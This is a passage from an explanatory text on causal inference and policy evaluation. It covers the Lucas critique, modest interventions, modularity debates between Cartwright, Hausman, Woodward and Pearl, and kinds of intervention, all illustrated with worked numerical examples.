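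A second difficulty arises when one explanatory variable affects another. Suppose skill equals 2 × practice + sleep, and each extra unit of practice reduces sleep by one unit. An extra unit of practice then raises skill by only 1, and someone who did not know about the lost sleep would wrongly reject the coefficient of 2.

The first theorem has critics too. Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, argues that some correct causal equations are not invariant if intervention is defined more narrowly. Cartwright herself says she does not know how to tell whether the treatment in a real randomised trial replaces a law or only changes a value, although the two require different tests.

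### Explaining away a failed test

A test can count against a model only if it is clear which actions correspond to which interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but now A always equals 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again and gets the result she predicted, which she takes as confirmation.

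If an action counts as an intervention only when the result matches the model, every model that fits the original data passes every test. At the school, coaching left skill unchanged, which counts against the reversed model, in which scores cause skill. But a defender of that model can say that coaching raised scores by 6, which lifted skill by 5, and also separately cut skill by 5, perhaps by taking time from lessons. With that addition, the reversed model fits the new data exactly.

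Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding rules lead to this trap:

- An action that produces the same result as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out is not an intervention.

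For any action that changes the data at all, someone who adopts all four has adopted Sofia's standard.

One solution is to recognise only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Another is to count an action as an intervention on a single variable even if other things changed too. Either would refute the reversed model of the school, but sensible models may also fail if the list of possible actions is long.

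A less strict rule counts only the simplest action that has the required effect. In a study of smoking, it would exclude people who took up smoking and also started a hard exercise routine. The rule's results depend on how "simple" is defined. In one of the paper's examples, a person can stand in any of three places on the left, two of which bring a reward and one a penalty. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place, which carries the penalty.

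In established sciences, researchers usually settle such matters through shared habits about how to run an experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that some newer subjects, such as making a language model more honest, lack these habits. Developers might train the model on human ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles, and they have no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention.

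The school has an easier task. If it states before the coaching starts that it will treat coaching as a change to scores alone, then unchanged skill will refute the reversed model. Anyone who defends the model by blaming lost lessons will need separate evidence, such as a timetable with fewer lessons.

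## Checking whether people will change their behaviour in response

Students decide how much to practise at home, and they may decide differently once they know the school's plans. Suppose a school adds one supervised hour a week, which counts as one unit of practice, and each student then drops half an hour at home. Skill still rises by 2 for each unit of practice, but only by 1 for each hour the school adds. If the extra hour lasted a single week, students might not change their habits, and skill would rise by the full 2. A short trial could therefore show twice the gain per added hour that a permanent timetable would produce.

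Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas pointed out that the equations in the large forecasting models of the time summarised people's decisions about spending, investing and producing. Those decisions depend on the prices, incomes and taxes people expect, and a new policy changes what it is sensible to expect. A planner who uses the old coefficients to predict the effects of a new policy is assuming that people will not respond differently under it. Lucas proposed writing the coefficients as θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows, so that a change in the rule alters both the policy variables and the way people respond to them.

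### Producers who see only their own price

Lucas's best-known case is the link between inflation and output. Producers want to make more when the price of their own product rises relative to other prices, but not when all prices rise together. Each producer sees only its own price, so it has to guess which has happened.

Let p be the general price level and pᵢ the price in market i, both in logarithms, so that small differences are roughly percentage differences. The price in market i is pᵢ = p + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the relative price, with mean 0 and variance t. Producers expect from experience that the general level will be m, and it varies around m with variance s. Both p and zᵢ are Gaussian, and they are independent.

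The best guess of p given pᵢ is a regression line. The covariance of p and pᵢ is s, and the variance of pᵢ is t + s, so a producer who sees a price of pᵢ puts the general level at

m + s/(t + s) × (pᵢ − m).

The producer takes the rest of the surprise, t/(t + s) × (pᵢ − m), to be a rise in the relative price, and raises output by b times that amount. The number b measures how willing producers are to shift work from one period to another. Averaged over many markets, the relative prices cancel out, and output above its normal level is

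y = b × t/(t + s) × (p − m).

When b, t and s all equal 1, the slope of output on surprise inflation is 0.5. If producers expect prices to rise by 2 per cent and prices rise by 4 per cent, output goes up by 1 per cent.

A government that wants more output might try to produce larger surprises. Once these become normal, s is larger, and producers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. The table shows how this affects the gain from a surprise of typical size (the square root of s).

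| Variance of the general price level, s | Typical surprise | Slope | Gain forecast from the old slope | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Raising s from 1 to 9 cuts the slope to a fifth of its earlier value. Surprises are three times as large, but a typical one raises output by less than before, so the policy has weakened the relationship it was meant to use.

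Steady inflation fails for a simpler reason, which is that producers come to expect it. Suppose prices have risen by 2 per cent a year on average and producers expect 2. With a slope of 0.5, past data will fit the equation output = 0.5 × inflation − 1, where output is measured as the percentage above normal. A planner might conclude that inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 2 per cent above normal. But once producers expect 6, the equation becomes output = 0.5 × inflation − 3, and inflation of 6 per cent leaves output at its normal level.

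Adding past inflation to the equation and working out a long-run effect does not help either. Suppose inflation each year tends to be half the previous year's plus a constant, and producers know this. The fitted coefficients will be 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. They sum to 0.25, so the equation predicts that 4 extra points of permanent inflation would raise output by 1 per cent. The true effect is again 0, because producers would change the way they forecast. Most of the major models of the day had implied a permanent trade-off in simulations of this kind, and Lucas concluded that those simulations were irrelevant.

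### Eighteen countries

Lucas had already tested the prediction about s in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), using annual data from eighteen countries for 1951 to 1967. For each country, he estimated how much a 1 per cent rise in total money spending raised real output in the same year. If the theory is right, the effect should be smaller in countries where spending is more erratic.

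In sixteen countries with fairly stable prices, the estimates ran from 0.287 to 0.910 per cent, with the United States at the top. The estimate was 0.011 in Argentina and 0.022 in Paraguay. The variance of spending growth in each of these two countries was more than ten times that in any of the others.

The gap is striking, but Lucas admitted that the sample really provided only two points, the volatile countries and the rest. The pattern is hard to see among the other sixteen countries. Spending was steadier in Sweden than in the United States, yet Sweden's estimate was lower, at 0.287. Argentina and Paraguay also had average inflation of about 22 and 16 per cent a year, while no other country averaged much above 4. Firms that face high inflation have a reason to change their prices more often, which would also weaken the effect of spending on output, whether or not anyone was confused about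 relative prices. The data are therefore weak evidence for Lucas's mechanism. They are better evidence that the trade-off changes with policy, since both explanations imply that it shrinks under policies like those of Argentina and Paraguay.

In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied wages in Britain from 1857 to 1987 and in the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of price inflation changed. The two main shifts came with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold.

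### Whether people expect the policy to last

The critique can mean that a policy will do more or less than the data suggest. In Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying equipment, the credit does more.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and wears out by 15 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 14 per cent. A year's use costs the firm the price plus interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. Without a tax credit, that is 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the price to 90, but it also makes next year's machines cheaper, so the used machine is worth 76.5 instead of 85. A year's use then costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9. If everyone knows that the credit will end after this year, the used machine is still worth 85, so a year's use costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6. The saving is 11.4, which makes the temporary credit almost four times as strong an incentive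 to buy now.

Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regarded each one as permanent. With the same interest and depreciation rates as above, Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect they assumed. The figure is above 4 because firms that expect the credit to return invest less while it is off. It would probably be somewhat lower if firms needed more than a year to adjust, but the size of the error shows that firms' beliefs about a policy can matter more than its terms.

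Lucas also argued that the old coefficients may fail even within a year or two, because some responses to policy are immediate. When a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people immediately spend a larger share of their reduced income because they know the surcharge will end. Slower responses can still do harm later, though policymakers seldom take them into account. The models' good forecasts did not show that the coefficients were stable, because forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and adjusting the constants after each run of errors.

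### The search for parameters that policy does not change

Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. In the producers' case, s depends on policy, but b reflects tastes and technology, such as how easily firms can store goods, and t reflects changes in demand between markets. Lucas saw no reason for b or t to change systematically with policy. An economist who knows both can work out the slope for any s. Economists call parameters like b and t policy-invariant, and later built models of the whole economy on them. In these models, households and firms plan ahead given their tastes, their technology and the government's rule. To study a new rule, economists put it into the model and work out everyone's decisions again.

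Such parameters are hard to estimate from a single policy. Suppose the slope was 0.5 while s was 1, and there are no separate data on relative prices. Then b = 1 with t = 1 fits, but so does b = 5/9 with t = 9. If s rises to 9, the first pair gives a slope of 0.1 and the second gives 0.28. The economist could rule out the second pair, and forecast a slope of 0.2 for s = 4, only after a second period in which s was 9 and the slope was 0.1. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can establish policy invariance from one regime, meaning a period under one policy rule. The survey, which covers research on inflation and interest rates, finds that many coefficients economists had called structural depend on the model used to estimate them.

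Even the parameters of models built to meet the critique seem to move. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) fitted a model of this type to US data but let its parameters drift over time, and the households and firms in the model knew that the parameters could drift. They found strong evidence of change in how the central bank set policy and how firms and households set prices and wages. The pricing parameters moved with inflation.

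That correlation casts doubt on a common assumption, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, that a firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. If the chance is 1 in 4 each quarter, prices last a year on average. But a firm that would lose a lot by keeping an old price during high inflation will presumably change it sooner. The chance of a price change would then depend on firms' decisions, and so on policy, and Lucas's argument would apply to Calvo's assumption as much as to the equations it replaced. The correlation can't prove that inflation caused the change in pricing, but we would expect to see it if firms choose when to reprice.

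A parameter that summarises a varied population can also change when no individual's tastes do. Suppose each worker takes a job only if take-home pay exceeds some personal minimum. Thirty people in a town have minimums between £15 and £16 an hour, and five have minimums between £11 and £12. When take-home pay is £16, a cut of £1 makes thirty people stop work. After a tax rise has lowered pay to £12, another cut of £1 makes only five stop. A model with one typical worker would need a different taste-for-work parameter at each tax level, even though no worker's minimum has changed.

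Statistical tests of how much the Lucas critique matters in practice have given conflicting results. Vansteenberghe cites one study that found it mattered only modestly for monetary policy, another that found the usual test too weak to detect its effects in small samples, and a third that found some forward-looking models less stable than the backward-looking ones they were meant to improve on. Classifying a parameter as a taste or a technology therefore doesn't show that it will stay the same when policy changes.

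### Changes too small to alter expectations

A policymaker can do without a full model by making only changes that people will take for ordinary variation. In the producers' case, a single surprise barely changes s, so the slope of 0.5 still gives the right forecast. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) turns this idea into a check that a central bank can run before it acts.

Leeper and Zha suppose that policy switches at random between a regime of low money growth and one of high. People can't see which regime they are in and infer it from past money growth. An intervention then has a direct effect, which is what would happen if beliefs about the regime stayed the same, and a further effect if people start to think the regime has changed. An ordinary linear model captures only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by the standard deviation it would have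 under the usual policy surprises, and call the intervention modest if the result is well below 2 in absolute value.

On this measure, the persistence of surprises matters more than their size. Suppose monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 1 and each one raises prices permanently by its own amount. Over 48 months, random surprises partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 7. A surprise of 2/3 is small for any one month, but repeated every month it adds up to 32, more than four times that standard deviation. Leeper and Zha's simulations, which use a fuller model, give the following results for output after four years. Both effects are in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

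| Surprises, in standard deviations | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 every month | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 every month | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 a month for four months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 every month, where high-growth regimes last 1 year instead of 10 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 2/3 every month, where the two regimes are closer together | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first row, people gradually become convinced that the regime has changed, which cancels the whole gain in output. The four huge surprises in the third row convince them almost at once, but they return to their earlier belief when the surprises stop. The linear model would be misleading for the first few months and about right after four years. The last row shows that a high score is only a warning, because beliefs make little difference if the regime people might expect instead is much like the present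 one.

Modest changes can still be worth making. Leeper and Zha studied the choices facing the US Federal Reserve in autumn 1990. Raising its main interest rate to about 9 per cent for four months, instead of letting it fall to about 7, was a modest change, scoring −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. According to their model, it would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 per cent, and the chance of inflation below 5.5 per cent in both of the next two years from 36 to 57 per cent. Holding the rate at 8.2 per cent for four years was not modest, despite the lower rate. It scored −7.09 for output, because the Federal Reserve would have had to depart further and further from its usual behaviour as the economy changed.

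The argument assumes that people firmly believe in the present regime. If they are already in doubt, a small intervention can change their beliefs, and Leeper and Zha acknowledge that the score may then give no warning. The argument also assumes that people judge policy by what the bank does, so it would fail if an announcement told them that the rules had changed, however small the first step.

### Building a new policy out of past surprises

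*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) offers a different method for an announced and lasting change of rule. McKay and Wolf assume that people care about the path they expect interest rates to take, whether it results from a rule or from a departure from one. If so, an economist can imitate a new rule by combining past surprises that together produce the same expected path.

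In a two-year example with invented numbers, oil prices jump and the central bank raises interest rates, as its current rule requires. The question is what inflation would have been if the bank had kept rates unchanged.

| Event | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the present rule | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Surprise A: the rate rises this year only | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
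| Surprise B: the bank announces now that it will raise the rate next year | 0 | +1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Oil shock, minus twice A, minus B | 0 | 0 | +4.3 | +3.0 |

Christopher Sims and Tao Zha's older method uses only surprises like A, one each year. It would subtract twice A this year and a fresh A next year, which gives inflation of 4.0 and then 2.9. The rates are the same as in the last row, but people spend the first year expecting a rise that never comes, which holds inflation down. McKay and Wolf avoid this error by including the announcement, so people expect the new path from the start. For a rule that responds to inflation or output, they look for the combination of surprises that makes the rule hold in every period, both in fact and in people's expectations.

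The proof also requires a linear economy, in which effects don't depend on the size or direction of a change. Many standard business-cycle models satisfy both conditions once economists approximate them with linear equations. But McKay and Wolf say the method is poorly suited to a new inflation target, which changes the state the economy settles into. It also fails where people learn things from policy that they can't learn elsewhere. This rules out the case most often used to explain the critique, that of the producers who see only their own price. Their slope contains s, which depends on how erratic policy is as well as on the path they expect.

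In principle, the method also needs a separate surprise for every period in which the new rule would change what people expect. McKay and Wolf had two series of surprises in US data, one mostly short-lived and one more gradual, and used the combination that came closest to each rule. For a setback to investment technology, the two series were enough to imitate fairly well a rule that responds to inflation and output. They were not enough to imitate a constant interest rate, because rates still fell too far in the closest match.

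Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, object that economists can't recover the effects of the surprises from the data. When announcements about later periods count as separate surprises, there are more surprises than recorded variables, and many sets of effects would fit the same data. The objection is sound if the economist has only those data. But McKay and Wolf rely on measures of the surprises constructed by other researchers, so their results depend on whether those measures isolate the bank's unexpected moves.

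Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply both approaches to choosing the path of US interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. When they assume that each quarter's rate comes as a surprise, the best path includes large surprises several quarters in a row. People would probably have stopped being surprised by then, so the assumption behind a modest intervention becomes hard to believe.

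When they instead assume that the bank announces the path in advance, and use three identified shocks, the advice depends on how they treat errors in the estimates. If they treat the estimated effects as exact, as most studies do, the recommended path differs in shape and sign from the one recommended with surprises. If they allow for the uncertainty, the recommended path in both cases is to raise rates at first and later reverse part of the rise. In their simulations, ignoring the uncertainty typically made the expected loss from choosing the wrong path almost eight times as large with surprises and three times as large with announcements.

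## Checking that one mechanism can be changed without changing others

Modularity is the assumption that each mechanism in a system can change while the others stay the same. It fails in Lucas's model because the slope of output on surprise inflation depends on the government's policy rule, so changing the rule changes the slope. It can also fail where expectations play no role, as in a machine where one part does two jobs.

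### Two forms of the assumption

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two forms of modularity. In the first, one can replace the equation for any single variable with a constant without changing the other equations. In the second, all the equations stay, but each variable has its own outside cause, which affects the rest of the system only through that variable. These outside causes must be free to take any combination of values. Cartwright calls a linear system of this second kind "epistemically convenient" if each outside cause also varies and they are all statistically independent, because randomised experiments on it are then easy to interpret.

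A system can have the first form without the second. Two lamps on one switch have the first form, because an electrician could connect one lamp to a separate dimmer and set its brightness without affecting the other. They lack the second form because the switch always changes both.

### When two outside causes move together

Suppose that skill (Y) depends on practice (X) and on individual feedback from teachers (F), neither of which affects the other:

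Y := 2X + 3F + U

The school has a fixed number of teacher hours. Supervising one more unit of practice uses time that would have provided half a unit of feedback, so changing X also changes F. If the school raises practice by 1, skill rises by 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. The estimated effect of practice in a trial would therefore be 0.5, when it is really 2.

In general, if X has an effect of c, another variable Z has an effect of d, and Z changes by k for each unit of X, the measured effect of X is c + kd. The error is kd, which here is −1.5. If each unit of practice reduced feedback by one unit, the measured effect would be −1, and practice would seem harmful.

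Neither a larger trial nor random assignment would solve this problem. Randomising makes the two groups alike at the start, but the classes given extra practice still lose feedback. The figure of 0.5 is a correct forecast for a school that will always take the hours for supervising practice from feedback. A school that hires extra supervisors would gain 2. The earlier case, in which practice cut into sleep, is different because practice itself causes the lost sleep, whoever supervises it.

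A school that knows k and d can subtract the error. Cartwright points out that needing these values is not an extra demand, because assuming there is no tie means assuming that kd equals 0, which also needs evidence. Drug trials measure the same kind of error. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill, which brings only the hope, so they don't have to find a way to deliver medicine without hope. The school could likewise withdraw teachers from the control classes for the same number of hours without adding any practice. Skill in those classes would fall by 1.5, and the gap between the groups would be 2.

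This method still requires that the school be able to cut feedback without adding practice. If the two could only change together, any c and d for which c − d/2 = 1/2 would fit the results. For example, practice might have an effect of 2 and feedback 3, or practice 1/2 and feedback 0, and no experiment within that system could distinguish these cases.

An intervention can also damage another mechanism. Woodward describes chambers of salt solution joined by pipes. With made-up numbers, the equations might be

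X₂ := 2X₁

X₃ := 4X₁

X₄ := 3X₂ + X₃

Raising X₁ by 1/2 raises X₂ by 1, but it also raises X₃ by 2, so X₄ rises by 5 instead of the 3 due to X₂ alone. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of X₂ could fit a new pipe that feeds only the second chamber and raises X₂ by 1. But if fitting it breaks the pipe from the first chamber to the third while X₁ is 10, X₃ drops from 40 to 0 and X₄ falls by 37. Woodward's condition M3 rules out interventions of this kind.

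### Modularity as a mark of causation

Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman think modularity is useful for testing causal relationships and is also part of what makes them causal. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) includes it in the definition of a mechanism. Hausman's reason is that people need causal knowledge because they act, and so need to know what will happen if they change something, whereas a spectator can get by with knowing which things go together.

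Haavelmo's car example shows why this is attractive. The equations for pull and resistance describe separate mechanisms, so a hill changes only the resistance equation. A different pair of equations, for speed and resistance, fits the records from a flat road equally well, but a hill changes both of them.

Hausman also has an empirical argument, which Cartwright discusses in *Causation*. The full cause of any effect includes many helping conditions besides the one or two factors people usually mention. So any two effects probably differ in some part of their causes, and someone could use that part to change one effect without changing the other.

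In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that anyone who believes that causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once the values of a variable's parents are known, the variable is independent of everything except its descendants. Many methods for inferring causal diagrams from data depend on this condition.

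The barometer example illustrates the core of the argument. When air pressure is A, the barometer reads A + u and the strength of storms is −A + v. Among days with the same air pressure, readings differ only because of u, which might come from a sticky needle. Since u affects only the reading, it works like an intervention on the reading. The reading does not cause storms, so this variation does not affect them. Readings and storms are therefore unrelated among days with the same pressure, as the Markov condition requires.

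The argument works only if u and v are independent, which is part of the second form of modularity. If they had a covariance of 1/2 for no reason, readings and storms would have the same covariance among days of equal pressure. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue that people who think of causes as means of manipulation do not expect such spontaneous correlations.

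### Disputes over the derivation

Cartwright claimed that the Markov condition typically fails when a cause works by chance and has by-products. Suppose a chemical process yields a product in 80 per cent of runs, and yields a by-product in exactly the same runs. Neither causes the other, so the condition requires them to be independent once the process is running. They would then appear together in only 64 per cent of runs, but they appear together in 80 per cent. The condition could still hold if some finer detail of the process determined both outcomes, because that detail would be a common cause, but no such detail exists if the process is fundamentally random.

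In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged gaps in their first argument and reconstructed it. They also questioned whether the condition typically fails for by-products of this kind.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that their premise concerns testing, not manipulation, because it says that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. Cartwright also calls the proof invalid and argues that relations can be testable in the required way without the Markov condition. The barometer example supports this last point. If u and v are correlated, the condition fails, but nailing the needle at randomly chosen readings would still show that readings do not affect storms.

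The philosopher Daniel Steel also found the argument invalid, and added that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. He attributed the invalidity to two features of Hausman and Woodward's definition of modularity. First, it concerns pairs of variables, while the Markov condition concerns whole groups. For example, if three coins always show an even number of heads, any two can be independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Second, their interventions cut a variable off from its usual causes, while the Markov condition describes the system with those causes still at work. Steel showed that reformulating modularity makes the argument valid, but doubted that the repaired argument gives much new insight into why the Markov condition holds.

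David Papineau argues more broadly in *The Statistical Nature of Causation* that Woodward's theory only partly explains how researchers infer causes from correlations, because its definition of an intervention already uses causal terms.

This dispute matters little to someone testing a single lever. They must be able to change that lever alone, or measure what else changes with it, and a correlation elsewhere in the system need not prevent this. Researchers who have only records depend much more on the Markov condition. Cartwright warns that two quantities can follow the same trend over time without any causal link, and admits that the proofs connecting invariance with causation also assume there are no such coincidental trends.

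### The toaster and the carburettor

Cartwright's best-known counterexample to modularity is a toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever, and the lever pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so the two move together as long as the toaster works as designed. The lever causes the rack to move, but the rack has no separate outside cause.

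Hausman's argument about helping conditions suggests that the bolt is such a cause. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of the reason the toaster's causal laws hold, not a cause operating within them. Even if it counted as a cause, it does not vary among toasters that match the design. It may vary among all the toasters a factory makes, but bolt faults may not be independent of other faults, since a careless shift could also misplace the sensor. A loose bolt also breaks the link between lever and rack, but the second form of modularity requires something that can move the rack to any position in its range.

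Requiring every causal system to be modular would also imply that nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused. If a device were sealed so that any attempt to reach one step disturbed all the others, we would have to say either that the device was impossible or that its steps did not cause one another.

The carburettor, which mixes petrol and air for a car engine, is a counterexample to the first form. Cartwright describes part of it with four equations.

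| Quantity | Direct causes | Parameters that depend on the shape of the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol in the chamber | Airflow, pumped petrol, petrol leaving the emulsion tube | α and α′ |
| Airflow | Air pressure in the chamber | β |
| Petrol leaving the emulsion tube | Petrol in the tube, air pressure in the chamber | γ |
| Air pressure in the chamber | Suction from the pistons, setting of the throttle valve | σ |

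Reshaping the chamber to change one equation also changes the others. Engineers design it this way because a separate mechanism for each connection would waste space and material.

In a carburettor, air speeds up in a narrow passage called the venturi, and the resulting drop in pressure sucks petrol out of a nozzle. Widening the venturi lets more air through but also weakens the suction, so a mechanic who overlooks the second effect may get the opposite of what they want. Suppose the venturi's area doubles and airflow rises by 50%. The air then moves at 3/4 of its old speed. Because the drop in pressure is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, it shrinks to about 9/16 of what it was, and less petrol comes out.

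Cartwright reports a suggestion from the philosopher Arthur Fine that people who consider modularity universal confuse the conditions that make a causal claim convenient to test with the conditions that make it true. Cartwright attributes their belief to wishful thinking, since modular systems are easier to study. If causation required modularity, then oddly, whether the lever moves the rack would depend partly on how the lever itself came to move. Cartwright does not want to discard modularity, and accepts that in modular systems it makes good sense to ask what would happen if one cause alone changed.

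The toaster example seems to refute the claim that modularity is part of what causation means. It is a weaker objection to requiring modularity before relying on a simple experiment, because Cartwright agrees that such an experiment is easier to interpret when the system is modular.

### Replacing one equation at a time

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, defends deleting one equation and keeping the rest. He treats the deletion as a step in a calculation, which doesn't assume that anyone can carry it out in practice. For example, governments can restrict cigarette advertising, but no law or campaign available today can stop people smoking. The effect of smoking on cancer is still well defined, and researchers can sometimes work it out from feasible experiments.

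Pearl also argues that equations with a shared parameter can be changed separately. Two falling objects both accelerate at g, and nobody can change g for only one of them, but someone can catch the first object. Its equation then becomes a₁ = g + f/m₁, where m₁ is its mass and f is the force from the hand. If f equals −gm₁, the first object stops accelerating while the second keeps falling as before. Similarly, a regulator on the emulsion tube could fix the flow of petrol without changing the shape of the chamber. Pearl considers economic equations mostly modular in this sense, because one can change people's behaviour by giving them different information. For example, a researcher can test how gender affects hiring by changing what employers believe about an applicant's gender.

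This answers part of Cartwright's objection. Someone can override one equation's result even when mechanisms share a part, so the first form of modularity holds more widely than the carburettor example suggests. But the regulator doesn't help a mechanic who is about to widen the venturi, because widening it changes the shared part itself.

Pearl also claims that one can analyse a complicated real action by breaking it down into changes to single equations. In *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright*, Pearl (2010) asks for a single problem that this framework can't formulate. The carburettor is probably not one, since a model that includes the chamber's shape as a variable can represent the widening as a single change with several effects. But somebody first has to notice that the shape matters, and the four equations leave out how widening affects the suction, which Cartwright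 found in a verbal description of how a carburettor works.

### What to look for

It therefore helps to list what keeps each equation true, including equipment, people, money and rules, and to look for anything listed for more than one equation.

The part that two mechanisms share may be a person. If the teachers who supervise practice also mark the test, a programme that changes how they spend their day may also change how they mark, and scores could rise without any change in skill.

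Shared budgets are easy to miss because they don't appear in the equations. In the feedback example, the equation for skill doesn't show that practice and feedback draw on the same teacher hours. A pilot can hide the problem if a grant pays for extra staff. The gain per unit of practice would then be 2 in the pilot but 0.5 in the full programme, which is staffed from the school's own hours. Before using a pilot's result, the school should check whether the full programme will get its teacher hours from the same source.

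A single setting can also govern several mechanisms, as the width of the venturi does. In a school, class size may affect how much feedback each student gets, how noisy the room is and how carefully teachers mark. Anyone who plans to change such a setting needs to predict the effect on every mechanism it governs.

If the school can raise practice in two ways that draw on different resources, it can try both, perhaps using its own teachers in some classes and paid outsiders in others. If only practice changes, both methods should raise skill by about 2 per unit of practice. Gains of 0.5 and 2 would show that at least one method also changes something else that affects skill. Equal gains are weaker evidence that only practice changed, because both methods might disturb the same thing.

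## Describing what the available intervention really changes

An available intervention may change two mechanisms at once, even if each could in principle be changed alone. For example, a drug meant to raise the level of one substance in the blood may also raise blood pressure by a different route. Anyone relying on a trial of such an intervention should first write down which variables it acts on and how.

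### Four kinds of intervention

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, classify interventions by how they change the joint distribution of all the variables. If the causal diagram is right, that joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. An intervention replaces some of these conditional distributions and leaves the others unchanged.

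| Kind | What it replaces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | P(X given its parents) becomes P′(X) | A coin toss decides which patients get a drug |
| Soft | P(X given its parents) becomes P′(X given its parents) | A payment adds $10,000 a year to people's incomes |
| Fat-hand | The terms for X and for a second variable W both change | The drug torcetrapib raises one kind of cholesterol and, separately, blood pressure |
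| Unknown targets | The terms for a set of variables change, and nobody knows which set | A gene-editing tool cuts DNA at unintended sites |

In ordinary medical records, age affects both who takes a drug and how well they recover. Assigning the drug by coin toss removes age's influence on who takes it, so age can no longer create a link between the drug and recovery. Many variables can't be randomized this way. Assigning incomes by lot would be very expensive, and unethical if anyone drew too little to live on. Adding $10,000 to what people already earn is easier, but their incomes will still depend on their education and family background. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite an argument that beliefs can only be changed softly, because what a person believes always depends partly on what they believed before.

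A soft intervention leaves old confounding in place, so a regression on the resulting data can still be biased. Take the school where motivated students practise more, so that the records give a slope of 2.5 from practice to skill when the true effect is 2. Suppose a coin toss picks half the students to do one unit of practice beyond their usual amount. A regression of skill on practice across all the students then has a slope of 2.4, which still includes some of the effect of motivation. But the students picked are on average 2 points more skilled than the others, which matches the true effect because the coin toss is unrelated to motivation. The school should therefore compare students by the result of the toss, not by how much they practised.

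Soft interventions have an advantage for mapping a whole system, because setting a variable surgically hides its usual causes. Suppose a system has eight variables and no hidden common causes. If each experiment can target only one variable, researchers may need seven experiments with either kind of intervention. If it can target several at once, Eberhardt and Scheines show that researchers may need four experiments with surgical interventions but only one with soft interventions, though that one needs a larger sample.

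Whether an intervention is surgical doesn't depend on whether anyone knows its targets. In *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) give the example of a chemical that completely silences a handful of genes without anyone knowing which ones, which is a surgical intervention with unknown targets. Injecting a cell with extra copies of one gene's messenger RNA is a soft intervention with a known target.

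### How large the error is

Suppose an action changes the lever X by a and a side variable W by b, and the goal Y responds linearly to X and W with coefficients c and d. Then Y changes by ca + db, or c + db/a per unit of X. This figure mixes the effects of X and W, as did the one for the school where extra practice cut into feedback.

Attributing an intervention's whole effect to the variable it targets can reverse the sign of that variable's estimated effect. Suppose that each tenth of the aphids killed on a crop raises the yield by 1 per cent, and each tenth of the local bees killed lowers it by 3 per cent. A spray kills six tenths of the aphids and three tenths of the bees, so the yield changes by 1 × 6 − 3 × 3 = −3 per cent. A farmer who counts only aphids would conclude that killing each tenth of them lowers the yield by half a per cent, and might start protecting aphids as a result.

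Whether the sign reverses depends on both the spray and the crop. Any spray that kills more than one tenth of the bees for every three tenths of the aphids will lower the yield. A more selective spray that kills half of the aphids and one tenth of the bees will raise the yield by 2 per cent.

### Total cholesterol

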